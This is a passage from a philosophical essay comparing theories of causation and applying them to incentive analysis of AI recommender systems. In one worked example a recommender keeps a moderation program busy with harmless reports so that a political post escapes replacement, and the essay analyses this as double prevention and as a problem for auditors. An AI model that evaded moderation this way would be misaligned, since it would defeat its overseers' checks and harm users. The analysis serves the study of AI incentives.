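In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011, published in final form in 2015), Woodward replies that the argument holds the wrong things fixed. Experimenters control for other causes of Y to avoid mistaking their effects for those of X. The brain state is what the opinion consists of in this person, not a further cause that happens to change at the same time, and the opinion could not have changed without it. Woodward therefore allows an intervention to change whatever its target consists of, provided the remaining causes stay fixed. Critics answer that such an experiment can no longer show whether the opinion or the brain state caused the effect. Baumgartner had argued that an earlier weakening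 of Woodward's conditions either fails to cover high-level properties that affect lower-level ones or leaves claims about them meaningless.

Woodward's reply is enough for incentive analysis. A designer worried about manipulation needs to know whether a system could get more clicks by changing opinions, and the answer is the same whether we attribute the clicks to the opinion or to the brain. A practical problem remains because users can be polarised in more than one way. Suppose users polarised over taxes click on political posts with probability 0.95, and users polarised over a local dispute with probability 0.65. The figure of 0.8 in the recommender example is correct only for an even mixture of the two, and setting a user's opinion to "polarised" has no single effect on clicks. The analyst has to divide the variable more finely or specify how the opinion would be changed.

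### Starting from the agent instead

Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed a rival theory in 1993 that makes agency the basic notion. On this theory, A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They measure effectiveness by agent probabilities, meaning the probability of B supposing that the agent freely chose to bring about A. A freely chosen barometer reading is not evidence about the air pressure, so it does not make a storm more likely. They think this avoids circularity because we all have direct experience, from an early age, of doing one thing and thereby achieving another, and we need no concept of causation to have that experience.

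The theory suits causal influence diagrams in one respect, since both represent a deliberating agent and what it can achieve. But free choices can mislead, as the experimenters with the dial and the useless drug showed, and adding conditions to exclude those cases turns the theory into interventionism. The theory also has trouble with causes that nobody can bring about. Menzies and Price's example is the friction between continental plates that caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. They argue that the plates resemble, in their intrinsic features, the artificial simulations that seismologists can manipulate. Woodward, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that small models often leave out processes that become important at full scale. The model must have the same causal processes as the plates, so the theory relies on the concept of causation it was meant to explain.

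Incentive analyses need to include causes that the agent cannot control. Mr Jones would gain by controlling the weather but cannot, and many arrows upstream of a decision represent influences the agent cannot change. It is also unclear whose experience of acting could give meaning to the arrows in a recommender's diagram, since the recommender may have no such experience and its designers do not choose the posts.

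### What makes causal inference work

Interventionists describe what would happen if we changed things, but they say less about why dependence runs in one direction. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, addresses this by examining how scientists infer causes from correlations without intervening. For example, if anxiety and weight both correlate with high blood pressure but not with each other, researchers who have included all common causes can infer that each influences blood pressure. Papineau asks what causation must be like for such inferences to succeed.

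Papineau's answer depends on the influences that an equation leaves out. Suppose blood pressure is H = aW + bA + e, where W is weight, A is anxiety and e stands for everything else that matters. We can rearrange this to calculate weight from blood pressure, as W = (H − bA − e)/a. But e contributes to the variation in blood pressure, and it now appears in the unexplained part of weight too, so the two unexplained parts no longer vary independently. They are independent when the equations run from causes to effects. Papineau proposes that causation consists in this pattern. X causes Y if X is an ancestor of Y in a system of deterministic laws whose unexplained terms are probabilistically independent. He grants that one can contrive systems that fit the pattern but run against the true causal order, and suggests further requirements to exclude them, such as that a system must remain valid when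 we add more variables.

Structural causal models already have this form, since Carey and colleagues assume independent exogenous terms. Papineau complains that people who use such models usually take the direction of the arrows for granted, and his proposal would explain that direction. Interventions then matter less. Randomly assigning X is informative because it removes the correlation between X and the other causes of Y, but the causal structure was there beforehand. Papineau also doubts that Woodward can handle effects that cancel, as with the contraceptive pill, without assuming that the interventions used to define direct causes are free of cancellation.

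Papineau's proposal cannot distinguish between the appendix's two models, in which X copies D exactly. Neither model has unexplained terms, so independence holds trivially whether utility is X + D or 2 × D. Papineau could answer that every real quantity has some independent source of variation, but this is often untrue in software, where one variable may copy another perfectly on every run. An engineer can still overwrite the copy and see whether the reward changes, so the interventionist has the better answer for arrows inside a program. The behaviour of users and markets, however, varies for many independent reasons and is hard to set at will. For arrows involving them, Papineau's account better explains why anyone should trust an arrow that no experimenter has tested.

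## The counterfactual account: causes as events without which the effect would not have happened

Woodward explains causal claims in terms of other causal claims. The philosopher David Lewis tried to explain them in terms of particular facts, laws of nature and what would have happened if things had been different. In *Causation* (1973), he started from David Hume's remark that without the cause the effect "never had existed".

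Lewis's basic relation is causal dependence between particular events, such as conversations, collisions and deaths. If c and e are distinct events that both occurred, e depends causally on c if e would not have occurred without c. Lewis counts c as a cause of e if a chain of events leads from c to e, each depending causally on the one before. He added the chains because he thought causation must be transitive, and because they help with preemption, in which a backup would have produced the effect anyway. Preemption remained the main difficulty for his account, though.

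Defining causation by chains of dependence counts more events as causes than an incentive analysis needs. Suppose a notification leads a user to open an app on a laptop instead of a phone, and the user clicks on a post just as they would have on the phone. The laptop visit depends on the notification, and the click depends on the laptop visit if we assume that without that visit the user would not have opened the app at all. The notification is therefore a cause of the click, although the user would have clicked without it. The recommender has no instrumental control incentive on the choice of device, because switching from laptop to phone does not change any payoff. Incentive concepts therefore need Lewis's causal dependence rather than his broader relation of causation.

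*Causation as Influence* (Lewis 2004, expanded from work published in 2000) replaces all-or-nothing dependence with graded influence. Roughly, c influences e if altering c in various modest ways would alter whether, when or how e occurs. Lewis compares this to wiggling each part of an unfamiliar machine to find out which parts are connected. One event then causes another if a chain of influence links them. This brings the account closer to structural models, in which a function also relates a range of causes to a range of effects. But it also admits trivial causes, such as a distant planet whose gravity slightly alters the flight of a thrown rock. Lewis replies that we may ignore negligible differences, as we do when we call a dusty box empty. Incentive analysts also have to ignore negligible differences, since even a tiny effect on expected utility is enough for an instrumental control incentive.

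### Finding the closest alternative

Lewis evaluates counterfactuals by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A were true, C would be true" holds if some world where A and C are both true is more similar to the actual world than any world where A is true and C is false. Which counterfactuals are true therefore depends on what makes worlds similar.

Lewis developed his answer in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), in response to an objection by the philosopher Kit Fine. If President Nixon had pressed a button connected to a faultless system for launching nuclear missiles, it seems there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world in which the signal fails in the wire looks much more like ours than a world in ruins does, so Lewis's definition appears to give the wrong result.

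Lewis assumes deterministic laws and compares several worlds in which Nixon presses the button. In one, history matches ours until shortly beforehand, when a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, contrary to our laws, and the holocaust follows. In another, nothing violates our laws, but the entire past is different. In a third, a second small violation stops the signal, but Nixon's fingerprint stays on the button and a tape preserves the click. In a fourth, a huge collection of violations removes every trace and history rejoins ours exactly. For the counterfactual to be true, the world with the extra neurons and the holocaust must be the closest. Lewis therefore proposes these priorities, in descending order:

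1. Avoid large, widespread and varied violations of law.
2. Maximise the region of space and time that matches the actual world exactly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity.

Lewis calls the violations miracles. He accepts a small miracle just before the supposed event to avoid backtracking, which means changing the past to fit the supposition. In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so one could argue that if he asked, there would have been no quarrel and Jack would help. Lewis grants that we sometimes reason this way, but he excludes such reasoning when judging what causes what. Otherwise we could argue that if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would have stayed high and there would have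 been no storm, and conclude that the falling barometer caused the storm.

Backtracking would also spoil the test for an instrumental control incentive. Suppose a polarised user saw political posts, and we want to know how likely a click would be if the user were moderate. In the recommender example, the probability is 0.3 if we leave the posts as they were. If we instead infer from the user's moderate opinions that the posts were apolitical, it is 0.5, which mixes the effect of opinions with the direct effect of the posts.

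Lewis could have stipulated that the past stays the same when we evaluate a counterfactual. He thought this rule worked in ordinary cases, but it would have excluded time travel and backward causation by definition. He argued instead that the asymmetry between past and future comes from the way our world works. A small miracle in a few neurons can make history diverge from ours, but making it rejoin ours would take separate miracles to undo each trace, such as a fingerprint, a tape recording, memories and light that has escaped through a window.

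In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000), Elga argues that Lewis's priorities for comparing worlds don't guarantee a fixed past for many ordinary irreversible processes, such as frying an egg. If we take the state of the world just after the egg has cooked, shift a few molecules slightly, and use the laws to calculate what came before, we get a past in which nobody cracked an egg, because only an extraordinarily precise arrangement of molecules leads back to a raw one. That world needs only one small miracle to match ours exactly from the time of the shift onward. An analyst can still fix the past by stipulation, but that assumes the direction of dependence Lewis hoped to explain.

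### The case for Lewis's account

If Lewis's analysis could be repaired, it would provide an account of what causal knowledge is ultimately about, which interventionism lacks. On his view, causal knowledge is about particular facts, laws and the similarity of possible worlds.

His account also applies directly to single cases. Facts about a particular user and the laws of nature determine whether it is true that the user would not have clicked without the political posts, even if nobody can repeat the occasion. We can also use a structural model to answer this question, as we did for Anna and the online lecture, but only after choosing the model's functions, and Lewis's account explains what would make that choice correct.

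Lewis also defends the account by pointing to the variety of causes. He notes that the collision of billiard balls has little in common with the way a low-carbohydrate dinner lowers blood sugar, or the way a congressman contributed to his own defeat by praising a prosecutor. Lewis thinks an analysis of causation has to reveal what these cases share, and that counterfactual dependence is the best candidate. Incentive analysts face similar variety, since one diagram may contain electrical signals, political opinions and a reward.

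Lewis also gives an account of control that suits the analysis of incentives. Someone controls an outcome if the outcome depends on what they do, and what they do depends on which outcome they want. A recommender controls polarisation, for example, if polarisation depends on the posts it chooses and it would choose different posts if its reward favoured moderate users. A recommender that polarises users as a side effect meets only the first condition.

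Lewis's theory of choice uses the same counterfactuals. In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), he argued that agents should choose the option they expect to bring about the best results, and not the one that would merely be the best news. The agent considers various dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies how everything the agent cares about depends on its present actions. The value of an option A is

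U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K),

where P(K) is the agent's probability for hypothesis K and V(A and K) is the value of taking A if K is true. The agent does not revise P(K) on the supposition that it takes A.

In a structural model, each setting of the exogenous terms determines one dependency hypothesis, because the functions then give the outcome of every available action. The 0.60 for political posts and 0.49 for apolitical posts are averages over these settings. An analyst who calculates an optimal policy this way already treats the agent as a causal decision theorist.

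### Comparing the two logics

For simple suppositions, Lewis's and Pearl's methods agree. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Causal Counterfactuals* (Galles and Pearl, 1998) identifies a principle called composition. By this principle, if showing a certain user political posts would polarise the user and produce a click, then showing the posts and also setting the user's opinion to polarised would produce a click too. Lewis's logic contains a corresponding rule. Galles and Pearl concluded that structural models without cycles place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's logic.

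In *From Causal Models to Counterfactual Structures*, Halpern (2013) found that causal models without cycles correspond exactly to a subclass of Lewis's systems of possible worlds. The correspondence fails for some cyclic models, even when their equations always have a single solution, because of a rule about "or" that Galles and Pearl had set aside as irrelevant. In *A Lewisian Logic of Causal Counterfactuals*, Zhang (2013) identified which structural models obey all of Lewis's principles. Causal influence diagrams have no cycles, so analysts can translate simple claims about them into Lewis's terms.

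The translation does not always work in reverse. Lewis allows several worlds to tie for closest, so if nobody tossed a coin, he need not say that it would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails, had it been tossed. A structural model without cycles gives one answer once the exogenous terms are fixed. Incentive analysts rely on this uniqueness when they write X(d), since with ties there may be no single value that X would take.

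*Interventionist Counterfactuals* (Briggs 2012) extended the structural approach to more complex suppositions, where larger differences from Lewis's account appear. One concerns strong centering, Lewis's principle that no other world is as similar to the actual world as the actual world itself. Under this principle, supposing something already true changes nothing, whereas an intervention replaces the function that determines a variable even if the variable keeps its value.

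For example, suppose a recommender shows a user political posts exactly when the user asks for them, and the user clicks exactly when the posts are political. The user asked, saw political posts and clicked. Consider this claim: "If the recommender had shown political posts, then if the user had not asked for them, the user would still have clicked."

On Lewis's account the claim is false. The recommender did show political posts, so the closest world is the actual one. In that world, if the user had not asked, the recommender would have shown other posts and the user would not have clicked. On Briggs's account the claim is true. Setting the posts to political disconnects them from the request, so if we then remove the request, the posts stay political and the user still clicks. Briggs's logic therefore gives up modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A and "if A, then B". The structural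 reading marks a distinction that incentive analysts need, though losing modus ponens may seem a serious drawback. Fixing an agent's action removes its policy of responding to what it observes, even if the action stays the same, so someone studying response incentives has to leave the policy in place.

The accounts also differ about suppositions containing "or". Suppose the user would have clicked on sport but not on weather, and that showing sport would have been the smaller departure from what happened. Lewis's account implies that the user would have clicked if the recommender had shown sport or weather, because only the possibility closest to what happened matters. On Briggs's account this claim is false, because the user would have to click under each way of making the supposition true. A designer who wants assurance about both alternatives should prefer Briggs's reading, although it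 means we cannot always replace a supposition with a logically equivalent one.

A different problem is that Lewis counts every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent as true, because no possible world makes it false. If a user's opinion cannot change while their brain state stays the same, then it is true that the user would have clicked had their opinion changed in this way, and also true that they would not have clicked. A structural model with separate variables for the opinion and the brain state gives a definite answer, but that answer may be meaningless. Lewis's account gives the analyst a reason to distrust that answer only if they already know that the combination is impossible.

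### Acting otherwise in a deterministic world

If the laws of nature are deterministic, they and the distant past determine everything an agent does. Had the agent acted otherwise, either something would have violated the laws or the past would have been different. Lewis accepts a small violation of the laws, which he calls a miracle. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2023) note that Pearl objected to such miracles and used structural equations and interventions instead. Analysts can usually follow Pearl, since replacing a function in a model requires no claim about physics. The difficulty returns if the agent's payoff depends on the past or on the laws.

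Ahmed, in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, imagines a woman called Suzie who believes that determinism is true and that she can still choose freely. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world on a certain day in 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she will now lower her hand. She can raise or lower it, with these results:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
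| Raise hand | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Lower hand | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Suzie cannot influence what the world was like in 10 million BC, and raising her hand leaves her $9 better off whether P is true or false. Causal decision theory therefore recommends raising it. But if she raises it, nothing determined that she would lower it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. The theory therefore recommends an act she knows will lose $1 over one she knows will win $1.

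Ahmed adds that the problem arises even without strict determinism. Suppose a past condition Q holds in 20% of cases where people raise their hands and 80% of cases where they lower them. Raising wins $3 if Q holds and loses $1 otherwise, while lowering wins $1 if Q holds and loses $3 otherwise. Raising is $2 better whether or not Q holds, yet people who raise their hands lose 20 cents on average and people who lower them gain 20 cents.

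Interventionists face the same problem. In a causal influence diagram of Suzie's choice, her hand and P would each have an arrow to utility, but there would be no arrow from her hand to P. The optimal policy is therefore to raise her hand.

In *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, Dorr (2016) keeps the laws intact and lets the past differ. If you had blinked once more, history would have been different all the way back, but so slightly that almost everything we ordinarily say about it would still be true. Lewis had doubted that two law-abiding worlds could stay so similar for long, because small differences tend to grow. Dorr replies that in our best deterministic theories nearby states evolve continuously, so two histories that start close enough together stay as similar as we like for any finite time. On this view, P would be true if Suzie lowered her hand and false if she raised it, so she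 should lower it.

Other bets cause trouble for Dorr. Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, describes an agent who is certain that determinism is true and that the universe began in exactly condition c:

| | The universe began in c | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

The agent should obviously take bet a and collect $10. But suppose the past would have been different had the agent chosen differently. Then an agent about to take a should think that b would have paid $11, and an agent about to take b, who expects $1, should think that a would have paid nothing. Either way, causal decision theory favours b. Lewis's view leads to the same bad advice if the bets are on whether a miracle occurs, since it implies that one would have occurred had the agent chosen differently.

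Gallow holds that if the agent had chosen differently, there would have been no miracle and the initial conditions would have been the same. In Lewis's logic, we can combine these two claims and infer that the agent would not have chosen differently. Gallow rejects the rule for combining them, so the agent can bet sensibly on both the laws and the initial conditions. But P concerns only the distant past, so holding it fixed still favours Suzie raising her hand, and a defender of this view has to accept that she loses.

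Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, shows why the problem is so hard to avoid. Let D be a deterministic theory that an agent thinks more likely than not. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, implies that the agent now raises a hand. The agent can influence neither D nor H, so a causal decision theorist wants their probabilities to stay the same whichever action the agent supposes. If the agent supposes raising a hand, D implies H, so D can be no more probable than H. If the agent supposes not raising a hand, D implies not-H, so D can be no more probable than not-H. Since the probabilities of H and not-H add up to one, D can have a probability of at most one half, which contradicts the assumption that the agent thinks D more likely than not.

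This affects every theory that values an option by its expected value on the supposition that the agent takes it. Gallow's view is not affected because it lacks the combining rule, so suppositions no longer yield ordinary probabilities. Elga also describes a proposal by Sandgren and Williamson, who leave out combinations of acts and dependency hypotheses that conflict with the laws. He describes another by Joyce, who denies that cases like Suzie's are genuine problems of the kind where causal reasoning should prevail. Fusco (2023) defends causal decision theory by treating laws as predictors of the agent's choice. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, agrees with Ahmed about bets on the laws but not about bets on the past. He notes that if Suzie bets on the proposition that the past causes her to lower her hand, the proposition is true only if she lowers it, so it may not be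 outside her control. The more exact version of P, about the state of the world on one ancient day, is less open to this reply.

These cases do not undermine ordinary calculations about clicks and opinions, because few designers will reward a system according to the microscopic state of the world in 10 million BC. But they show that neither miracles nor interventions fully account for an agent's options. A program that can prove what it will do raises a related difficulty, because supposing that it acts otherwise contradicts what it has proved.

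### What Lewis adds to a structural model

An analyst with a structural model can already calculate most of the counterfactuals that incentive concepts require. Lewis's account helps chiefly in deciding whether the model's variables can represent causes and effects. He requires a cause and its effect to be distinct, so that neither is part of the other and neither logically implies the other. Speaking, for example, does not cause speaking loudly. Clicks cause utility in Lewis's sense if utility is a separate number that the training program computes and stores, but not if "utility" is just the analyst's name for the number of clicks. The analyst should know which of these the diagram represents before reading an arrow from clicks to utility as causal.

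The account is less helpful when it is unclear what to suppose happened instead. Suppose a user had not become polarised. The smallest change would leave the user just short of whatever counts as polarised, with almost the same chance of clicking. Lewis notes that we usually imagine the event completely absent, and in his theory of influence he considers a range of alterations so that we need not choose one. In a structural model, the analyst has to name a value, such as "moderate", and say how clicks depend on it. That is more useful to a designer, even though there may be no fact about which value is the right one.

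Lewis also chose his priorities so that the counterfactuals we already accept would be true. This is a reasonable way to build a theory of meaning, but it cannot settle a dispute about whether political posts polarise a particular group of users. Researchers need experiments or other evidence for that, and Lewis offers no method for obtaining it.

True counterfactuals also do not guarantee modularity. It may be true that political posts would polarise a user and that polarisation would produce a click, even if any change to how opinions form would also change how the user responds to posts. The recommender calculation requires the structural equations to be independent of one another, but Gallow argues in *A Theory of Structural Determination* that reading such equations as counterfactuals cannot secure this independence.

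## The process account: causes as physically connected to their effects

Lewis and the interventionists explain causation by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Process theorists look instead at what physically links a cause to its effect. When a thrown rock breaks a window, the rock carries momentum from the thrower's hand to the glass, and process theorists hold that this makes the throw a cause of the breakage. Hume argued that we only observe one event following another, never a connection between them. The philosopher Wesley Salmon believed that physical processes are the connections Hume was looking for.

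### From marks to conserved quantities

Salmon published his first version of the theory in 1984. He needed a way to tell causal processes from sequences that merely look like them. In his standard example, a spotlight rotates in the middle of a round building. The light travelling from the lamp to the wall is a causal process, but the bright spot that sweeps along the wall is not, although it moves smoothly and predictably. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* points out that such a spot could even move faster than light if the wall were far enough away.

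Salmon's test for a causal process was whether it can carry a mark. A red filter placed in a beam of light turns the light red all the way to the wall. If the filter is held against the wall instead, the moving spot turns red only there and becomes white again as it moves on.

Nancy Cartwright found a flaw in this test. Suppose someone fits a red lens to the lamp just before the spot reaches the filter on the wall. The spot turns red at the filter and stays red, so it seems to carry a mark. To exclude this case, Salmon had to add the requirement that the spot would have stayed white without the filter. In *Causality without Counterfactuals* (1994), Salmon quotes Philip Kitcher's objection that such counterfactuals had become so central to the theory that one could in principle drop the processes. Salmon gave up the test and adopted an idea from the philosopher Phil Dowe.

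Dowe's theory relies on conserved quantities, such as momentum, energy and electric charge, whose totals stay the same in a system that nothing enters or leaves. Dowe, in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, gives two definitions, which amount to the following:

- A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has some conserved quantity.
- A causal interaction is a meeting of such paths at which the objects exchange a conserved quantity.

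The rock's flight is a causal process because the rock has momentum, and its impact is a causal interaction because the rock and the glass exchange momentum. Salmon added that a causal process must transmit the quantity by keeping it along the whole path without any exchange to replenish it. The moving spot of a spotlight is not a causal process because each patch of wall receives its energy from the lamp rather than from the previous patch.

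These definitions do not mention what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a baseball and a nitrogen molecule hit a window at almost the same moment and the window shatters. Salmon identifies the baseball as the cause by comparing momentum before and after the impact, rather than by asking whether the window would have survived the molecule alone. The ball's momentum just before impact roughly equals the combined momentum of the ball and the glass afterwards, whereas the molecule had far less momentum than the flying glass.

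### The case for physical connection

Whether a physical process links two events depends only on those events and what happens between them. An exact copy of the sequence, under the same laws, would contain the same connection whatever surrounded it. Philosophers call such a relation local and intrinsic. Counterfactual dependence is neither, because a backup cause that never acts can change what would have happened without the actual cause. Process theorists therefore expect their account to handle preemption well.

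Physical connections also exist whether or not anyone models them. On Woodward's account, adding a variable to a model can turn a direct cause into an indirect one, but the rock's flight does not depend on which variables an analyst includes.

The account seems to match how engineers justify their diagrams. To decide between the appendix's two models, where utility is X + D or 2 × D, an engineer can check which memory locations the reward calculation reads. If signals pass from the stored value of X into the calculation, the engineer seems to have good reason to draw the arrow from X to utility without running an experiment.

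Philosophers of biology developed a related view for systems too complicated to describe in terms of energy and momentum. In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described mechanisms as parts and activities organised so that they regularly produce certain changes. In Stuart Glennan's version, two events are causally related if and only if a mechanism connects them. Kistler, in *Metaphysics of Causation* (2024), suggests that the arrows of a causal model correspond to real mechanisms, and cites Pearl's remark that each arrow represents a stable and autonomous physical mechanism. This might explain modularity, which Lewis's account does not guarantee. If separate devices compute two functions, an engineer can usually replace one device without altering the other.

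But Glennan defines a mechanism as a system whose parts interact according to direct causal laws, so he takes causation between the parts for granted. Kistler concludes that mechanists need some other account of the most basic interactions, perhaps in terms of laws of nature or interventions.

### A gain without a connection

An agent can benefit from an act that no physical process connects to the outcome. Suppose the recommender has queued a political post on a delivery server, which will send it to a user at noon. At eleven, a moderation program on another server is due to check the queue and would replace the post with an apolitical one. The recommender can keep the moderation program busy from eleven until noon by reporting hundreds of harmless posts for it to check.

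With the click probabilities from the earlier example, the recommender gets 0.60 if it sends the reports, because the political post goes out. If it does not send them, the moderation program replaces the post and the recommender gets 0.49. The optimal policy is therefore to send the reports.

The recommender also has an instrumental control incentive on the replacement command. If it sent the reports but the moderation program still issued the command it would have issued without them, the click probability would fall from 0.60 to 0.49.

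The reports travel as electrical signals to the moderation server, which then computes for an hour and sends nothing to the delivery server during that time. Meanwhile, the delivery server reads the post from its disk and sends it to the user's phone, and the user clicks. Both sequences contain many causal processes and interactions, but they do not meet before the click, so nothing carries a conserved quantity from the reports to the user. The queued post connects the recommender to the user, but the recommender had queued it either way.

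This is a case of double prevention, because the reports prevent a command that would have prevented the user from seeing the post. *Two Concepts of Causation* (Hall, 2004) gives a wartime example. Suzy is flying a bomber towards its target. Hundreds of miles away, her escort Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. No physical process connects Billy's shot to the bombing, but the bombing would not have happened without it.

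Hall then changes the story so that the enemy pilot's base would have ordered him home. Billy's shot now makes no difference, although the shot, the crash and Suzy's flight could all be exactly as before. Likewise, if the moderation program's rules allowed political posts, the reports, the hour of checking, the delivery and the click could all be the same, but the recommender would gain nothing by sending the reports. Its incentive depends on a rule that the program never applied. The process account's apparent advantage is therefore a weakness here, because the events that connect an act to an outcome do not determine what the agent gains by the act.

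Hall concludes that we have two concepts of causation. One is dependence, Hall's name for Lewis's causal dependence. The other is production, in which the cause helps bring about the effect through a continuous series of events. Billy's shot is a cause of the bombing only in the sense of dependence.

Hall also argues that rational choice requires considering dependence. Suppose you care only about your team winning. It is certain to win if you stay on the bench and will probably lose if you play, but you could help produce a win only by playing. You should stay on the bench. Production matters if the agent values it, as when a player wants to contribute to the victory. Even then, the player has to consider how contributing depends on playing.

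Designers can make production matter to an AI system, perhaps by accident. Suppose they penalise the recommender for harmful posts it selects, but not for those other accounts publish. The recommender could still gain clicks by keeping the moderation program too busy to remove their harmful posts.

Withholding a post raises the same difficulty. Suppose the recommender leaves out a correction that would have made a polarised user more moderate. The user stays polarised and clicks, but no process runs from the missing correction to the click. In a causal influence diagram, withholding the correction is one of the values the decision can take. Hall notes that if dependence were enough for causation by omission, the causes of his typing would include a meteorite's failure to strike his house. The diagram excludes most such omissions because an incentive analyst considers only the actions available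 to the agent.

### Whether double prevention is causation

A process theorist might treat these cases as exceptions if they were rare. Schaffer (2000), in *Causation by Disconnection*, argues that they form a genuine type of causation that theories of physical connection cannot handle. In one of his well-known examples, pulling a gun's trigger moves a catch that was holding back a spring. The spring then drives the firing pin with energy that did not come from the shooter's finger.

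Computer circuits can also produce an effect by removing something that was preventing it. An inverter is a circuit that turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. In one simple design, a transistor connects the output to ground while the input is 1, which keeps the output at 0. When the input changes to 0, the transistor stops conducting, and the power supply raises the output to 1. The arrows an engineer reads off a program's architecture therefore do not always trace a conserved quantity from input to output, even inside a single chip.

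Dowe replies that prevention and omission are quasi-causation, which is closely related to genuine causation but distinct from it. Roughly, A prevents B if A happens, B does not, and A interacts with a process that would have caused B had A not happened. The reports prevent the replacement command in this sense because they interact with the moderation program, which would otherwise have issued it.

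Dowe thinks intuitions about particular cases cannot settle whether quasi-causes are causes. We readily say that someone caused a terrorist attack by failing to report what they knew. We are less willing to say that someone caused the death of some penguins by failing to fly to the Antarctic and fight off a shark, though both are omissions. Holding a person's head under water leads to death by preventing the person from getting oxygen, yet it seems a plain case of causing death. Dowe thinks we often confuse causation with quasi-causation because they are hard to tell apart and both can serve as means to an end.

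This last point is a serious concession for incentive analysis, which is about means and ends. An agent has no reason to prefer a cause to an equally effective quasi-cause. Analysts would therefore have to let an arrow stand for either, and Dowe defines quasi-causation by counterfactuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schaffer also doubts that Dowe's theory can evaluate these counterfactuals, because the theory describes causation only in the actual world. On Lewis's account, the closest alternative worlds contain small violations of our laws of nature, so our conservation laws would probably fail there.

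*Two Concepts of Double Prevention* (Skow, 2023) takes a position between Schaffer's and Dowe's. Skow counts interrupting something that is already preventing an outcome as causation, but not stopping it before it starts. Making the moderation program release a post it was already holding back would therefore be causation, while keeping the program busy beforehand would not. If the click probabilities are the same, the recommender gains 0.11 either way, so the distinction does not affect its incentives.

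### Connection without relevance

A physical connection can also exist without the relevant dependence. In Woodward's example, a player chalks a cue ball, which then rolls into the black ball and sinks it. Causal processes and interactions link the chalking to the sinking, but the chalk mark does not cause the black ball to sink. Similarly, a reward calculation might read the value of X and multiply it by zero. Signals would pass from X into the calculation, but changing X would never change the reward. The engineer therefore has to know both whether the calculation reads X and what it does with X.

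The difficulty is worse for variables such as opinions. A political post and an apolitical post can deliver the same amount of light to a user's eyes, so we cannot tell which one polarises by comparing the energy they transmit. Dowe has proposed a stricter condition that connects facts about particular conserved quantities, but being polarised is not an amount of any such quantity. His definitions of process and interaction also do not specify which end of a process is the cause. To identify the cause, Dowe and Salmon both turn to asymmetries in statistical correlations.

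### Transmitting information instead of energy

A post matters mainly for its content, which suggests that causes transmit information. Salmon listed information among the things that causal processes transmit, and John Collier and Phyllis Illari later developed accounts of causation as information transmission. Such accounts can also cover omissions, because silence can be informative. If no replacement command arrives by noon, the silence indicates that the moderation program was busy or had no objection. But the silence is informative only because a command might have arrived, so accounts that cover omissions this way cannot rely on actual connections alone.

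They also need a measure of information that distinguishes causes from correlations. Mutual information, the usual measure, is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is the same in both directions, and barometer readings have mutual information with storms although they do not cause them. In 2008, Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani proposed a measure of information flow that avoids this problem. In the simplest case, the flow from X to Y is

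I(X → Y) = Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ p(y | do(x)) × log₂ [p(y | do(x)) / q(y)],

where p(x) is the weight given to each setting of X, and q(y) is the average of p(y | do(x)) over those settings. If setting the barometer has no effect on storms, p(y | do(x)) always equals q(y), each logarithm is zero, and no information flows.

This measure ignores how an influence travels. Suppose the recommender chooses directly between political and apolitical posts, and we give the two options equal weight. The click probabilities are 0.60 and 0.49, so the information flow from posts to clicks is about 0.009 bits. In the moderation example, the click probabilities with and without the reports are also 0.60 and 0.49, so the flow from reports to clicks is the same, although a signal passes from the decision to the user in only one of the two cases. The measure correctly detects an influence in both because Ay and Polani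 define it by interventions. However, it also depends on the chosen variables and weights, so it lacks the independence from the modeller that made the process account attractive.

### Physical connection as evidence

Physical connection can help an analyst find out whether the arrows are right, although it does not explain what they mean. Kistler notes that medical researchers arguably need evidence of both mechanisms and statistical dependence to establish that smoking causes cancer. The same applies to the arrow from posts to opinions. If users who see political posts are more often polarised, researchers may suspect that some third factor explains both. Evidence of how the posts change people's minds makes it less likely that such a factor is the whole explanation.

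An analyst has to rule out more than a direct connection before omitting an arrow. In the moderation example, the delivery server's log of incoming messages contains no trace of the reports, so an auditor who relied on it would wrongly conclude that they had no influence. The auditor also has to check whether the recommender can reach anything capable of interfering with the delivery, including programs that sent no command on this occasion. If the recommender had no route to the moderation server, directly or through other systems, the auditor would have good reason to omit the arrow. Two copies of the same program could still make matching choices despite such isolation, but that is a different kind of correlation.

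Knowledge of physical connections also helps researchers design experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an intervention as a causal process that is suitably independent of the system under study. Suppose researchers randomly assign users to discussion groups. The experiment would violate Woodward's condition M2 if the recommender chose posts according to the assignments. If the researchers keep the list of assignments on a computer that the recommender cannot reach, they have a physical reason to believe that the recommender did not use it.

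## Incentive claims that no experiment can settle

A well-designed experiment can show how a change in opinions affects clicks on average, but response incentives and instrumental control incentives depend on comparisons within a single case, with every exogenous term held fixed. An experimenter sees each case only once, so cannot make these comparisons directly. Two models can therefore predict the same results for every possible experiment but imply different incentives.

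### A response that averages conceal

Suppose X is a random bit and E is the result of an independent fair coin flip, 0 or 1. An agent observes Z, chooses D, and earns 1 if D equals Z. In model A, Z equals E. In model B, Z equals X xor E, which is 1 if X and E differ and 0 otherwise. E is the exogenous term for Z, so experimenters can neither observe it nor set it.

| E | X | Z in model A | Z in model B |
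|---|---|---|---|
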